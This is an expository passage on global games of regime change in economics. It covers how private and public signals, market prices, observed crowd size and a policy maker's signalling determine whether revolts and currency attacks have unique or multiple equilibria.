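# Global games of regime change and the role of public information

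## The attack game and why private information selects one outcome

A regime change game is a model in which many people each decide whether to act against an existing arrangement, which gives way only if enough of them do. The arrangement may be a dictatorship, a fixed exchange rate, or a bank that has lent out most of its deposits. These situations are hard to analyse because each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. With the same grievances and the same government, a protester has good reason to go to the square if she expects it to be full and to stay home if she expects it to be empty.

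Economists long modelled crises with games that have multiple equilibria. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing their choice alone, and in these games both a mass attack and no attack can be equilibria. These models explain why crises can come suddenly, but not why one comes this year rather than last year. In global games, which theorists developed in the 1990s, each player sees the situation with a small private error, which is often enough to leave a single equilibrium. However, *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) showed that a regime's own defensive measures reveal something about its strength and can bring back multiple equilibria. Much of the later work on protests, propaganda and coups focuses on what people know and what they know about each other's knowledge.

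### A revolt against a regime of known strength

Suppose citizens can revolt against a regime. Each citizen either attacks or stays home, and A is the share who attack. The citizens' total size is set to one, and there are so many of them that no single person's choice affects the result. The regime has strength θ, which economists also call the fundamentals, and it falls if A is at least θ. For example, a regime of strength 0.3 falls if at least 30 percent of citizens attack.

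A citizen who stays home gets 0. One who joins an attack gets 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, where the cost c lies between 0 and 1. She therefore attacks if she thinks the regime will fall with probability at least c. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses these payoffs, and its static benchmark is the standard form of the game. The 1 stands for what only participants get. The payoffs can leave out what everyone would gain from a better government because a citizen gets that benefit whether or not she attacks, so it doesn't affect her choice.

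Andy Atkeson describes the same game as a riot in his published comment on *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001), by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. If enough people riot, they overwhelm the police and each rioter gets loot. If too few do, the police arrest them. Only the ratio of the two payoffs matters. If the loot is worth 3 and an arrest costs 2, a rioter breaks even when the chance of winning is two in five, so this is the game above with c = 0.4.

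Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody attacks, so everyone attacks. If θ is above 1, the regime survives even if everyone attacks, so nobody attacks. These two ranges are the dominance regions, where one action is best whatever the others do.

At intermediate strengths, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. If everyone attacks, then A = 1, the regime falls, and each attacker gets 1 − c, which is better than staying home. If nobody attacks, then A = 0, the regime stands, and a citizen who attacked alone would lose c. The actions are strategic complements, meaning that a larger attack by others makes a citizen more willing to attack. The model allows a regime of strength 0.05 and one of strength 0.95 to either fall or stand, without distinguishing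 between them, which is hard to believe of real regimes.

### Private signals and two conditions

Now suppose each citizen has only a private signal x about the regime, equal to θ plus an error that differs from person to person. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The signal might come from a cousin in the army, or from noticing how nervous the police looked at a checkpoint. Before the signals arrive, citizens regard every value of θ as equally likely. This "uninformative prior" is not a proper probability distribution, because it spreads evenly over the whole number line, but it causes no trouble as long as we use only the beliefs citizens hold after seeing their signals. A citizen with signal x then believes that θ is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation σ.

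A natural strategy is to attack when the signal is low. Suppose that every citizen attacks if her signal is at or below some cutoff x̂, and write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the regime's true strength is θ, the share of citizens with signals under the cutoff is

A(θ) = Φ((x̂ − θ)/σ).

This share shrinks as the regime gets stronger, so there is a borderline strength θ̂ at which the attack is just large enough. Weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive. The condition for the regime that just falls is

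θ̂ = Φ((x̂ − θ̂)/σ).

The cutoff must also make sense to the people who use it. A citizen whose signal is exactly x̂ has to be indifferent between attacking and staying home, which means that she gives the regime's fall a probability of exactly c. For her, the regime falls if θ is at or below θ̂, so the condition for the indifferent citizen is

1 − Φ((x̂ − θ̂)/σ) = c.

The same expression, Φ((x̂ − θ̂)/σ), appears in both lines. By the condition on the regime it equals θ̂, and by the condition on the citizen it equals 1 − c. Hence

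θ̂ = 1 − c and x̂ = 1 − c + σΦ⁻¹(1 − c),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. There is one solution, and the noise has no effect at all on which regimes fall.

With c = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the strength threshold is 0.6. Since Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.253, the signal cutoff is about 0.625. A citizen with a signal of 0.61 therefore attacks, even though her best guess is that the regime is slightly too strong to fall. She puts the probability that it falls at about 46 percent, and attacking is worthwhile above 40 percent. If the true strength is 0.5, about 90 percent of citizens attack and the regime falls easily. If it is 0.7, about 23 percent attack and the regime survives, so failed revolts of a definite size occur in this equilibrium.

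A higher cost of attacking lowers the threshold one for one. If c rises to 0.5, regimes between 0.5 and 0.6 now survive. A regime can save itself by raising this cost only if citizens infer nothing from the increase.

### Elimination from the two ends

The argument so far has found one equilibrium in cutoff strategies, but it has not ruled out others. Citizens might attack on some middling signals and not on others, or attack only when their signals are extremely low. A separate argument rules out these equilibria. It assumes much less than equilibrium play, namely that citizens are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on.

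Even if nobody else attacks, the regime falls if θ is 0 or less. With c = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, a citizen whose signal is below about 0.025 gives that event a probability of more than 40 percent, so she attacks no matter what she expects others to do. If everybody else attacks, the regime still survives if θ is above 1. A citizen whose signal is above about 1.025 finds this too likely to justify attacking, so she stays home.

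Every citizen can work this out about the others. She knows that at least those with signals under 0.025 will be in the street, and that group alone brings down any regime of strength up to about 0.135. The threat of a lonely arrest has receded a little, and now a citizen with a signal of up to 0.161 should attack whatever she believes about everyone else. The same reasoning works downward from the top. Citizens with signals over 1.025 will stay home, so regimes stronger than about 0.898 are safe, and people with signals over 0.924 should therefore stay home too. The rounds go on like this:

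| Round | Attack for certain if signal is below | Stay home for certain if signal is above | Regime surely falls up to strength | Regime surely survives above strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 0.135 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.924 | 0.234 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.854 | 0.309 | 0.778 |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The two bounds converge because the process can settle only at a pair of numbers that satisfies both conditions of the previous part, and there is only one such pair. Once the bounds meet, every signal except the cutoff has one surviving action. Every equilibrium uses only surviving actions, so there is only one equilibrium.

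The elimination argument requires citizens to think extreme values of θ are possible. If they were certain that θ lay strictly between 0 and 1, no one would have a dominant action, the first round would remove nothing, and both outcomes would remain. The extreme values need not be likely, however. In the example, a citizen with a signal of 0.5 is nearly certain that θ is well inside the middle range. She cares about the extremes because someone with a lower signal might care about them, and citizens with signals between the two know this.

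### The citizen at the cutoff

The threshold of 1 − c has a shorter explanation, which also shows that the uncertainty in this game is about the size of the attack. Consider the citizen whose signal is exactly x̂. The people who attack are those with lower signals than hers, so the size of the attack is the share of citizens below her. Her signal gives her no information about that share. A signal of 0.625 may come from a regime of strength 0.625, in which case half the citizens have lower signals, or from a regime of strength 0.75, in which case hardly anyone does. Because every θ was equally likely beforehand, she regards every attack size between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

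From her point of view, (x̂ − θ)/σ is a standard normal variable, so the size of the attack, Φ((x̂ − θ)/σ), is uniform between 0 and 1. The regime falls if the attack reaches θ̂, which happens with probability 1 − θ̂. Since she is indifferent, this probability equals c, so θ̂ = 1 − c. The argument does not require normal errors. In their survey *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) prove the corresponding result for any continuous distribution of the errors and for a wide class of two-action games, so long as the prior is uninformative.

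This is strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what other people will do rather than about the regime. If σ is 0.001, the citizen at the cutoff knows the regime's strength almost exactly but still has no idea whether 5 percent or 95 percent of her compatriots will turn out.

Few people would carry out an endless elimination before a demonstration, and Morris and Shin point out that nobody has to. A citizen could estimate θ from her signal, suppose that every turnout is equally likely, and choose the best action on that supposition. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally probable. In the revolt game, a citizen who follows this rule attacks if her signal is below 0.6. The exact cutoff is 0.625, and the gap closes as the noise shrinks. The supposition is false for most citizens. Someone with a signal of 0.4, for example,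 ought to expect a very large attack, but she would attack on either belief. This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory requires too much reasoning of people, although it shows only that a simple rule would lead to the same behaviour. Experiments would have to show whether people follow such a rule.

### What happens as the noise shrinks

With σ = 0.1, the share of people who attack falls gradually as regimes get stronger. With σ = 0.01, the signal cutoff moves to about 0.6025 and the fall is much steeper, so almost everyone attacks a regime of strength 0.55 and almost no one attacks a regime of strength 0.65. As σ approaches zero, the share approaches one for regimes weaker than 0.6 and zero for stronger ones. A slight weakening of the regime can then set off a large revolt, even though there is only one equilibrium at every strength. Atkeson thought this the most interesting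 feature of the result. Sudden change had been the main reason for using models with multiple equilibria.

The single outcome is often a bad one for the citizens. If everyone attacked a regime of strength 0.8, it would fall and each citizen would be better off by 0.6. When the noise is small, nearly everyone knows this, yet they stay home. When θ was common knowledge, a successful revolt was at least possible.

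If σ is exactly zero, both outcomes are possible again for every strength between 0 and 1. Even an error of one part in a million changes this, because common knowledge disappears as soon as there is any error. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, show this with errors that have a fixed maximum. Suppose the maximum is 0.1, and ask whether citizens know that the regime is above 0, so that it would not collapse by itself. A citizen with a signal of 0.55 knows this, since θ must be at least 0.45. Other people's signals differ from hers by at most 0.2, so she knows that everyone else knows it too. She also knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, but she would need a signal above 0.7 to go one step further. A smaller error makes this chain longer, but for any given signal it still ends after a finite number of steps, which is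 enough for the elimination to begin.

### From two players to currency crises

The method began as pure game theory. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, defined a global game as one in which chance draws the payoffs from a class of possible games and each player observes the draw with some noise. In one of their examples, two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while declining pays 0. A high θ favours the risky action here, whereas in the revolt it discourages it. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both declining are equilibria. With noisy signals and an uninformative prior, each player invests only if her signal is above one half.

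One half is also the point at which investing becomes the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players take the action that is better at those even odds. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, elimination leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. The same idea applies to a crowd, where the citizen at the cutoff considers every level of turnout equally likely.

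In 1998, Morris and Shin applied the method to a crowd of speculators in response to a particular kind of crisis model. Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) had described how speculation can itself make a currency peg too painful to keep, for instance when unemployment is high, so that the expectation of a devaluation brings it about. Morris and Shin accepted this mechanism but objected that it left the timing of attacks to forces outside the model. European currencies had been vulnerable for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year, but such a model could not explain why the attacks came when they did. It also could not settle whether a tax on currency trades would help, because it did not explain how speculators' beliefs arose.

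In their model, a government benefits from keeping its peg but bears a cost of defending it, which rises with the number of speculators who sell and falls as the economy gets stronger. They divide the possible states of the economy into three ranges. In the "unstable" range, the government gives up the peg even without an attack. In the "stable" range, the peg is so close to the market rate that the profit from an attack would not cover its transaction costs. In the middle range, the currency is "ripe for attack", and the peg may survive or collapse if the state is common knowledge. If speculators instead observe the state with small private errors, a single critical state replaces this middle range, and the government always gives up the peg below it.

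Another formula in the paper is wrong. Morris and Shin reason that, as the noise vanishes, the marginal speculator assigns probability one half to a devaluation, and they infer that the peg breaks where the gain from devaluation is twice the transaction cost. But by the ranking argument above, the probability of success is one minus the share of speculators needed to break the peg, which is one half only by coincidence. Their theorem that there is a single critical state does not need this step, but they rely on it for the policy conclusion that the amount of speculative money hardly matters when information is precise. In the revolt game, doubling the size of the crowd doubles the threshold from 0.6 to 1.2, however small the noise.

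Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, found that uniqueness holds for a broader class of error distributions and survives "sunspots", random events with no bearing on the economy that people might use to coordinate. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the result to games of strategic complements with any number of players and actions. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes. In some of these games, which outcome survives may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, but in the two-action revolt it does not.

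Most models of regime change still start from the basic game. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) uses the standard result that the threshold is one minus the cost, then lets the policy maker choose the cost. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies the cutoff rule to coups.

Atkeson raised what remains the most serious objection to the argument, and chose rioters as an example partly to avoid it. The argument requires citizens to hold different beliefs about whether the regime will fall. In a currency market, traders can all see interest rates and option prices. If the outcome depends only on fundamentals, traders should be able to infer it from those prices, and they would then all act on the same information and ignore their private signals. Rioters don't have such prices to guide them, so Atkeson thought the analysis might work well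 enough for them. But citizens also see some of the same information, and know that others have seen it.

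## Public signals and the return of multiple equilibria

Citizens learn much of what they know about a regime from public news. When they watch the same broadcast of a president faltering during a speech, each knows that the others saw it. The broadcast improves everyone's estimate of the regime's strength and lets each citizen infer what the others have probably concluded. If such news is precise enough, the revolt game again has multiple equilibria.

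### One signal that everybody sees

The revolt is as before, but there is now also a public signal z, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error that is the same for everyone. The public signal has precision α and the private signals have precision β = 1/σ², where precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. Angeletos and colleagues set up their static game in nearly the same way, but their z and α describe a belief that everyone shares before the private signals arrive. The mathematics is identical, so z can also stand for the regime's reputation.

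A citizen now sees both x and z and weighs them in proportion to their precision. She believes that θ is normally distributed with mean (βx + αz)/(α + β) and precision α + β.

The condition on the regime stays the same, because citizens still differ only in their private signals:

θ̂ = Φ(√β (x̂ − θ̂)).

The condition for the indifferent citizen becomes

Φ(√(α + β) · (θ̂ − (βx̂ + αz)/(α + β))) = c.

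Solving the first condition for the signal cutoff gives x̂ = θ̂ + Φ⁻¹(θ̂)/√β. Putting this into the second leaves one equation in the strength threshold:

Φ⁻¹(θ̂) = (α/√β)(θ̂ − z) + √(1 + α/β) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c).

If α is zero, this is the old result, θ̂ = 1 − c. If α is positive, both sides rise with θ̂, so they may be equal at more than one point. The left side is a curve that is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest at one half, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.51. The right side is a straight line with slope α/√β. A line no steeper than 2.51 crosses the curve once, wherever z happens to place it. A steeper line crosses it three times for some values of z. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every z if and only if

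β ≥ α²/(2π).

When this condition holds, the elimination argument also goes through, and there are no other equilibria of any kind.

Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the precision of the public signal, α, as well as on how precise private signals are relative to it. When α = 1, the equilibrium is unique even if private signals are six times less precise than the public signal, but when α = 100, they have to be about sixteen times more precise. For uniqueness, the standard deviation of the private error has to be small enough relative to the square of the public error's standard deviation.

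### Why public news counts for more than its accuracy

The case c = 0.5 is the simplest, because the last term vanishes and the threshold solves Φ⁻¹(θ̂) = α(θ̂ − z)/√β. Without a public signal, the threshold would be 0.5. The table gives the threshold when α = 4, for three values of the public signal and three levels of private precision. At this α, the condition for a unique equilibrium requires β to be at least 2.55.

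| Public signal z | β = 100 | β = 4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03, 0.50 or 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, the public signal is exactly as accurate as each private one. Reducing z from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers every citizen's estimate of θ by only 0.05 but raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.77.

Most of that rise comes from citizens responding to one another. Suppose each citizen hears the bad news and adjusts her own estimate, but still assumes that only regimes up to 0.5 will fall. She then attacks if her signal is below 0.6 instead of 0.5, and regimes with strength up to about 0.54 fall. Everyone can work this out, so attacking becomes attractive to citizens with still higher signals. The next round raises the regime threshold to about 0.58, and the one after that to about 0.62. It settles at 0.77, a total rise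 about six times as large as the first step.

The signal cutoff shows how much citizens rely on the public signal. The public and private signals are equally accurate, so a citizen who cared only about the regime's strength would need a private signal 0.1 higher to offset a public signal 0.1 lower. In equilibrium, the same drop in the public signal raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 1.14, more than six times as much. Morris and Shin call this effect the "publicity multiplier".

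The citizen at the cutoff also no longer regards every turnout as equally likely. With z = 0.4 and a private signal of 1.14, she suspects that most people have seen a lower signal, so she expects about 73 percent of the others to attack.

When private signals are poor, a small shift in expectations can reinforce itself. Suppose z = 0.5 and citizens start to expect that regimes with strength up to 0.51 will fall, rather than 0.50. With β = 4, their best response brings down regimes only up to about 0.509, so the expectation fades. With β = 1, it brings down regimes up to about 0.514, so citizens expect still stronger regimes to fall, and the threshold climbs until it reaches 0.97. An equally small shift in the other direction would send it down to 0.03. With β = 1, the threshold of 0.50 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one.

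If the regime's strength is 0.5, about 99 percent of citizens attack in one outer equilibrium and about 1 percent in the other, with the same news and the same private signals. The elimination argument still shows that citizens with signals below about −1.85 attack and those with signals above about 2.85 stay home, but nearly all citizens have signals between these values.

Whether there are multiple equilibria also depends on the value of the public signal, z. With α = 4 and β = 1, there are three thresholds only if z is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Outside that range, the signal is so discouraging or so encouraging that only one expectation is reasonable, and the threshold is close to 0 or 1. So in a country with good public information and poor private information, a revolt is hard to predict only when the news about the regime is mixed.

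### Which noise vanishes faster

The earlier result, that any amount of private noise selects one outcome, assumed no public information (α = 0). It still holds for any fixed α as private noise vanishes, because β eventually exceeds α²/(2π) and the threshold goes to 1 − c for every z. But there is no particular reason why private information should improve while public information does not. If the two are equally precise, several equilibria are possible once both errors have standard deviations below about 0.4.

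Hellwig (2002) showed in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* that, as signals improve, the equilibria approach those of the common-knowledge game if the variance of the public signal falls at more than half the rate of the private variance. This is a weak requirement, since it means roughly that if private errors shrink a hundredfold, the public error has to shrink more than tenfold. In a 2000 working paper with the same title, Hellwig had gone further and called Morris and Shin's critique "not robust", because several equilibria remain as long as there is some valuable public information. The published condition on rates is more careful and, unlike the earlier claim, agrees with the formula above.

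Hellwig's explanation is based on citizens' beliefs about one another's beliefs. With only private signals, a citizen can know θ almost exactly and still be quite unsure what others think that others think. A precise public signal removes both kinds of uncertainty. The dispute about whether global games eliminate multiple equilibria therefore depends on where public information comes from and how precise it is.

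### Prices and crowds as public signals

Atkeson's objection about market prices applies in full if a price reveals θ exactly, because θ then becomes common knowledge and both outcomes can again be equilibria. Real prices reveal θ only imperfectly, but *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) showed that multiple equilibria can return even then.

In their model, people first trade an asset and then decide whether to attack. The asset pays θ, so it is worth more if the regime is strong. Its supply is random and unobserved, with standard deviation s. A trader with private signal x who sees the price p buys (β/γ)(x − p) units, where γ measures her aversion to risk. Total demand is therefore (β/γ)(θ − p), and setting this equal to supply gives a price equal to θ plus an error with standard deviation γsσ².

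The price is thus a public signal, and its error shrinks with the square of the private error. Better-informed people trade more aggressively on what they know, so a random change in supply moves the price less. Suppose γ = s = 1. If σ is 1, the price has precision 1 and the equilibrium is unique. Halving σ raises β to 4, but it also raises the precision of the price to 16, and uniqueness then requires β to be at least 41. Improving everyone's private information has therefore produced several equilibria, whereas in the previous section smaller private errors kept the outcome unique.

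Prices of this kind are rare in politics, but other people's behaviour is often visible. Angeletos and Werning also consider a version without a market, which they motivate with bank runs and riots. Everyone sees a noisy measure of the size of the attack, A. For convenience, the measure is Φ⁻¹(A) plus an error with standard deviation s. Since A is Φ((x̂ − θ)/σ), the measure reveals θ with an error of standard deviation sσ. When private signals are precise, a slightly weaker regime draws a much larger attack, so the size of the attack reveals the regime's strength more precisely.

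If s = 0.2, a crowd of half the population will typically look like between 42 and 58 percent. There are then several equilibria for any σ below about 10, which covers practically every case of interest, since the relevant strengths lie between 0 and 1. A government that blocks footage of the square raises s. With s = 2, the same crowd might look like 2 percent or 98 percent, and there are several equilibria only if σ is below 0.1.

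In the simplest example in Angeletos and Werning, which has no strategic element, a talk show picks N people at random and they announce their signals to everyone. The average of their signals is a public signal with precision Nβ. The table compares the sources of public information.

| Public signal | Its precision | Several equilibria for some news if |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of fixed quality | α | β < α²/(2π) |
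| Asset price | β²/(γs)² | β³ > 2π(γs)⁴ |
| Observed size of the attack | β/s² | β > 2πs⁴ |
| Talk show with N guests | Nβ | β > 2π/N² |

Better private information makes the outcome unique only in the first row. In the other three, public precision grows faster than the square root of private precision, which is enough to meet the condition for multiple equilibria.

Multiplicity takes a somewhat different form when people observe the crowd. A citizen who sees a given crowd report and private signal has one best choice. But the same regime, with the same error in the reports, may produce either a report of a large crowd, which draws people out, or a report of a small one, which keeps them home. Similarly, in another version of the market model, the asset pays less when the attack is larger. A higher price then discourages attackers, which makes the asset more valuable. Demand can therefore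 rise with the price, and several prices can clear the market.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, more precise private information can make outcomes more erratic. Suppose γ = s = 1 and c = 0.5, and the supply of the asset is one standard deviation above normal for reasons unrelated to the regime. The price falls, which makes the regime look weaker than it is. If private errors have standard deviation σ = 1, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.84. If σ = 0.8, the equilibrium is still unique, but the threshold rises to 0.89. When the quality of the public signal is fixed, smaller private errors have the opposite effect, because people give the public signal less weight.

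These models have two limitations. First, citizens respond to the size of an attack that is still under way, which ordinary game theory does not allow. Angeletos and Werning address this with a version in which a few people move early on their private signals and the rest see a noisy report of what they did. The results are similar, and this version seems closer to a real protest. The second limitation is more serious. The public signal may contain noise that does not shrink as private signals improve. If the asset's payoff is only loosely related to θ, its price never becomes a very precise signal of θ, and the equilibrium is unique again when private signals are very good. A report of crowd size can have the same defect if it always partly reflects the weather or an unrelated event such as a football match.

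It also matters little whether everybody sees the same report. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) let each player receive a private signal about the others' actions, as when a citizen judges the crowd from her window. Several equilibria are possible when these signals are precise, but there is only one when they are poor.

In currency crises, the interest rate can reveal information as a price does, but it also changes what an attack costs. In Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005), *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, traders choose between a domestic bond that pays r and a dollar that gains only if the central bank devalues. A higher r makes the bond more attractive but may also suggest that a devaluation is near. If the second effect is stronger, people buy fewer bonds as r rises, so several interest rates can clear the market. When the central bank devalues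 because high rates are harmful, there are multiple equilibria almost regardless of how much traders can learn from the rate. When it devalues because it is losing reserves, there are multiple equilibria only if the supply of bonds responds enough to the interest rate or random shocks to that supply are small. If supply does not respond at all, the equilibrium is unique. The version published in 2006 concludes that, special cases aside, the uniqueness results of global games "do not apply to market-based models of currency crises". This conclusion is fair for currencies, but whether it extends to revolts depends on how well people can see each other.

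### Choosing the outcome by choosing the noise

The dependence on public information is one instance of a broader criticism, that the theorist who picks the form of the noise also picks the outcome. In the revolt with c = 0.5, suppose both signals become more precise while α stays equal to 2√β. The equilibrium is always unique because α/√β is 2, below the limit of 2.51. However precise the signals are, the threshold is 0.77 if z is 0.4 and 0.23 if z is 0.6. If the regime's strength is 0.6 and everyone's private signal is close to that, nearly everyone attacks when z is 0.4 and nearly everyone stays home when z is 0.6. In both cases, citizens are almost certain that the strength is about 0.6, almost certain that others are almost certain, and so on for any number of steps.

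Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), give a two-player version of this example, taken from Morris and Shin, and prove that it is typical. An action is rationalizable if it survives the kind of elimination described earlier. Whenever a player has several rationalizable actions, a suitably chosen, arbitrarily small change in her beliefs can make any one of them her only rationalizable action, and further small changes do not undo this. The theorem requires every action to be clearly best in some conceivable circumstances, which is true in the revolt game because the regime might be hopeless or invincible.

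A slight departure from common knowledge usually gives a single outcome, as Carlsson and van Damme found. But an observer who knows people's beliefs only approximately, and only up to some finite order, cannot tell which outcome it will be. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions that survive small errors about beliefs are those that hold for every rationalizable action, so narrowing the set of equilibria adds no robust predictions.

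A natural objection to the example is that such a misleading public signal is improbable. If β is 10,000, then α is 200 and the public error has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A public signal as low as 0.4 about a regime of strength 0.6 would then occur about one time in 430, and if β were a million it would practically never occur. Someone judging the model before any signals arrived would say that z is nearly always close to θ, and that regimes fall below about 0.5 and survive above it, as in the benchmark. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris took this "ex ante" view in 1997, requiring that a small change in a game also be small in terms of prior probabilities. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that in many situations there is no earlier stage at which people agreed on the odds. People have beliefs, and the prior is a device for describing them. This is hard to dispute for a revolt, since there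 is no known distribution from which the strength of a regime is drawn. But it also means that a modeller has to defend particular beliefs on other grounds.

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the theorem relaxes every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which is often a stricter test than the situation calls for. This objection carries weight in games where some payoffs are beyond doubt, but less in the revolt game, where the global-games argument itself requires citizens to take the extreme cases seriously. Applied work has largely kept the single equilibrium. In a review for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, Anand and König (2026), *Multiple equilibria?*, recommend the global-games method because it yields testable predictions and allows comparisons of policies, but they stress that fragility depends on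 how information is structured. Given the theorem, the predictions are only as reliable as the justification for the chosen information structure.

### Beliefs about rank

The better defence of the global-games answer rests on what its versions have in common. A second example from Weinstein and Yildiz, adapted from Ariel Rubinstein's "e-mail game" of 1989, helps here. As before, investing pays each of two investors θ if the other invests and θ − 1 if not. At θ = 0.4, investing is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other will invest with probability at least 60 percent, so not investing is the risk-dominant choice.

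Suppose θ is either 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only the first player learns which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms receipt, and then the first computer confirms the confirmation. This continues until a message goes missing, and each message goes missing with probability one half. At θ = −0.4, the first player does not invest. A second player who receives nothing puts the odds at two to one that θ is −0.4, so he does not invest either. If the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she puts the odds at two to one that her message went missing and he received nothing, so she does not invest. By the same reasoning, neither player invests after any number of confirmations.

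If the alternative to 0.4 is 1.2 rather than −0.4, investing is certain to be profitable at 1.2, and the same chain of reasoning leads everyone to invest. In both versions, after many messages the players know that θ is 0.4, know that they know it, and so on for many steps, yet they invest in one version and not in the other.

This example depends on the odds of two to one. A player always thinks the other is probably one message behind her, and so expects the other to act like someone closer to the start of the chain. If only one message in ten went missing, the odds would be ten to nine. Refusing to invest would still spread along the whole chain, because a player would think the other had at most a 47 percent chance of investing. But investing would stop after the first step, since 53 percent is less than the 60 percent required. With nearly even odds, only the risk-dominant action can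 spread along the whole chain.

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, turn this idea into a general result. A player's rank belief is the probability she assigns to her payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's. In the revolt, this is the probability she assigns to her signal being higher than another citizen's. They prove that a player has only one rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, and they argue that this drives the selection results in the literature. When the noise is small and private, every citizen thinks she is equally likely to be above or below anyone else, and everyone knows this about everyone. An early draft by Morris and Shin (2007) gives conditions for a unique outcome that are not stated in terms of the relative precision of public and private signals, which is an advantage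 because nobody can measure β for a crowd.

A public signal also changes citizens' rank beliefs. With α = β = 4, a citizen whose signal is 0.5 above the public one thinks there is a 66 percent chance that another citizen's signal is lower than hers. Raising β to 100 lowers this to 55 percent, which is why very precise private information brings back the benchmark. This does not happen in the model with the asset price, because the price becomes more precise faster than private signals do and pulls rank beliefs away from one half.

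The reply therefore works against only some of the perturbations of Weinstein and Yildiz. It gives a reason to reject those in which each player believes that the other is systematically behind her. Even odds that the other is ahead or behind are a sensible assumption when citizens have no reason to think themselves unusual, but a citizen has such a reason when her private impression of the regime differs sharply from what everyone has just seen on television. The regime is often the source of what they saw, and it knows more about its own strength than they do.

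## Policy as a signal: the 2006 model of policy traps

When a government declares a curfew or brings in troops from the provinces, citizens infer that an attack has become more dangerous and that the government thought the measure worthwhile. The basic revolt game leaves out the second inference, so in that game a higher cost of attacking can only help the regime. In their 2006 model, Angeletos and colleagues let a policy maker who knows the regime's strength choose that cost. Multiple equilibria then return, even if citizens have very precise private signals and receive no public signal from outside.

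### The policy maker moves first

The game has three stages. First, the policy maker learns θ and sets r, the cost of attacking. She can set r at its minimum, r₀, for free, but a higher r costs her C(r), which increases with r. Next, citizens observe r and their private signals and decide whether to attack. Finally, the policy maker sees the size of the attack, A, and gives up the regime if A exceeds θ.

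Citizens have the same payoffs as before, with r as the cost of attacking. The policy maker gets θ − A − C(r) if the regime survives and −C(r) if it falls. So θ is both the largest attack the regime can withstand and the value of survival to the policy maker. The last stage only gives the policy maker a reason to abandon the regime, and the results are the same if the regime collapses automatically when A exceeds θ.

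As a running example, let r₀ = 0.5 and C(r) = 2(r − 0.5), with normally distributed private errors and σ = 0.1. Raising the cost of attacking to 0.6 costs the policy maker 0.2, and raising it to 0.7 costs her 0.4. If the cost of attacking always stayed at 0.5, regimes with strength below 0.5 would fall.

A regime of strength 0.1 would never bear a cost of 0.2, even to stop the attack altogether, because its survival is worth only 0.1. A regime of strength 0.9 has no reason to bear it either, since hardly anyone attacks it even when the cost of attacking is at its lowest. A citizen who sees r = 0.6 can therefore conclude that the regime is neither very weak nor very strong. The elimination argument begins from these two extremes, so it cannot start once citizens have ruled them out.

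### The equilibrium without intervention

Suppose citizens attack if their signals are below 0.5, whatever r is. The size of the attack then doesn't depend on r, so no policy maker gains by raising r. Since all regimes keep r at r₀ = 0.5, citizens learn nothing from observing it, and their best signal cutoff is the same as in the basic game with c = r₀. This is the inactive-policy equilibrium. In the example, the signal cutoff and the strength threshold are both 0.5.

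The equilibrium also depends on what citizens would do if the policy maker surprised them by setting r = 0.6. Attacking would then be worthwhile only if the regime had at least a 60 percent chance of falling. A citizen with a signal of 0.5 would still be indifferent if she took the surprise as a sign that the regime was probably a little weaker than 0.5. The bad news about the regime would exactly offset the higher cost of attacking, and citizens would behave as though they had ignored the policy.

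### Equilibria with intervention

Now suppose that citizens expect a regime in trouble to raise the cost to r* = 0.6. If r is at least 0.6, nobody attacks. If r is lower, citizens attack when their signals are below some cutoff x*. A rise to 0.55 therefore deters nobody, and a rise to 0.7 deters no more citizens than a rise to 0.6, so the policy maker chooses between 0.5 and 0.6.

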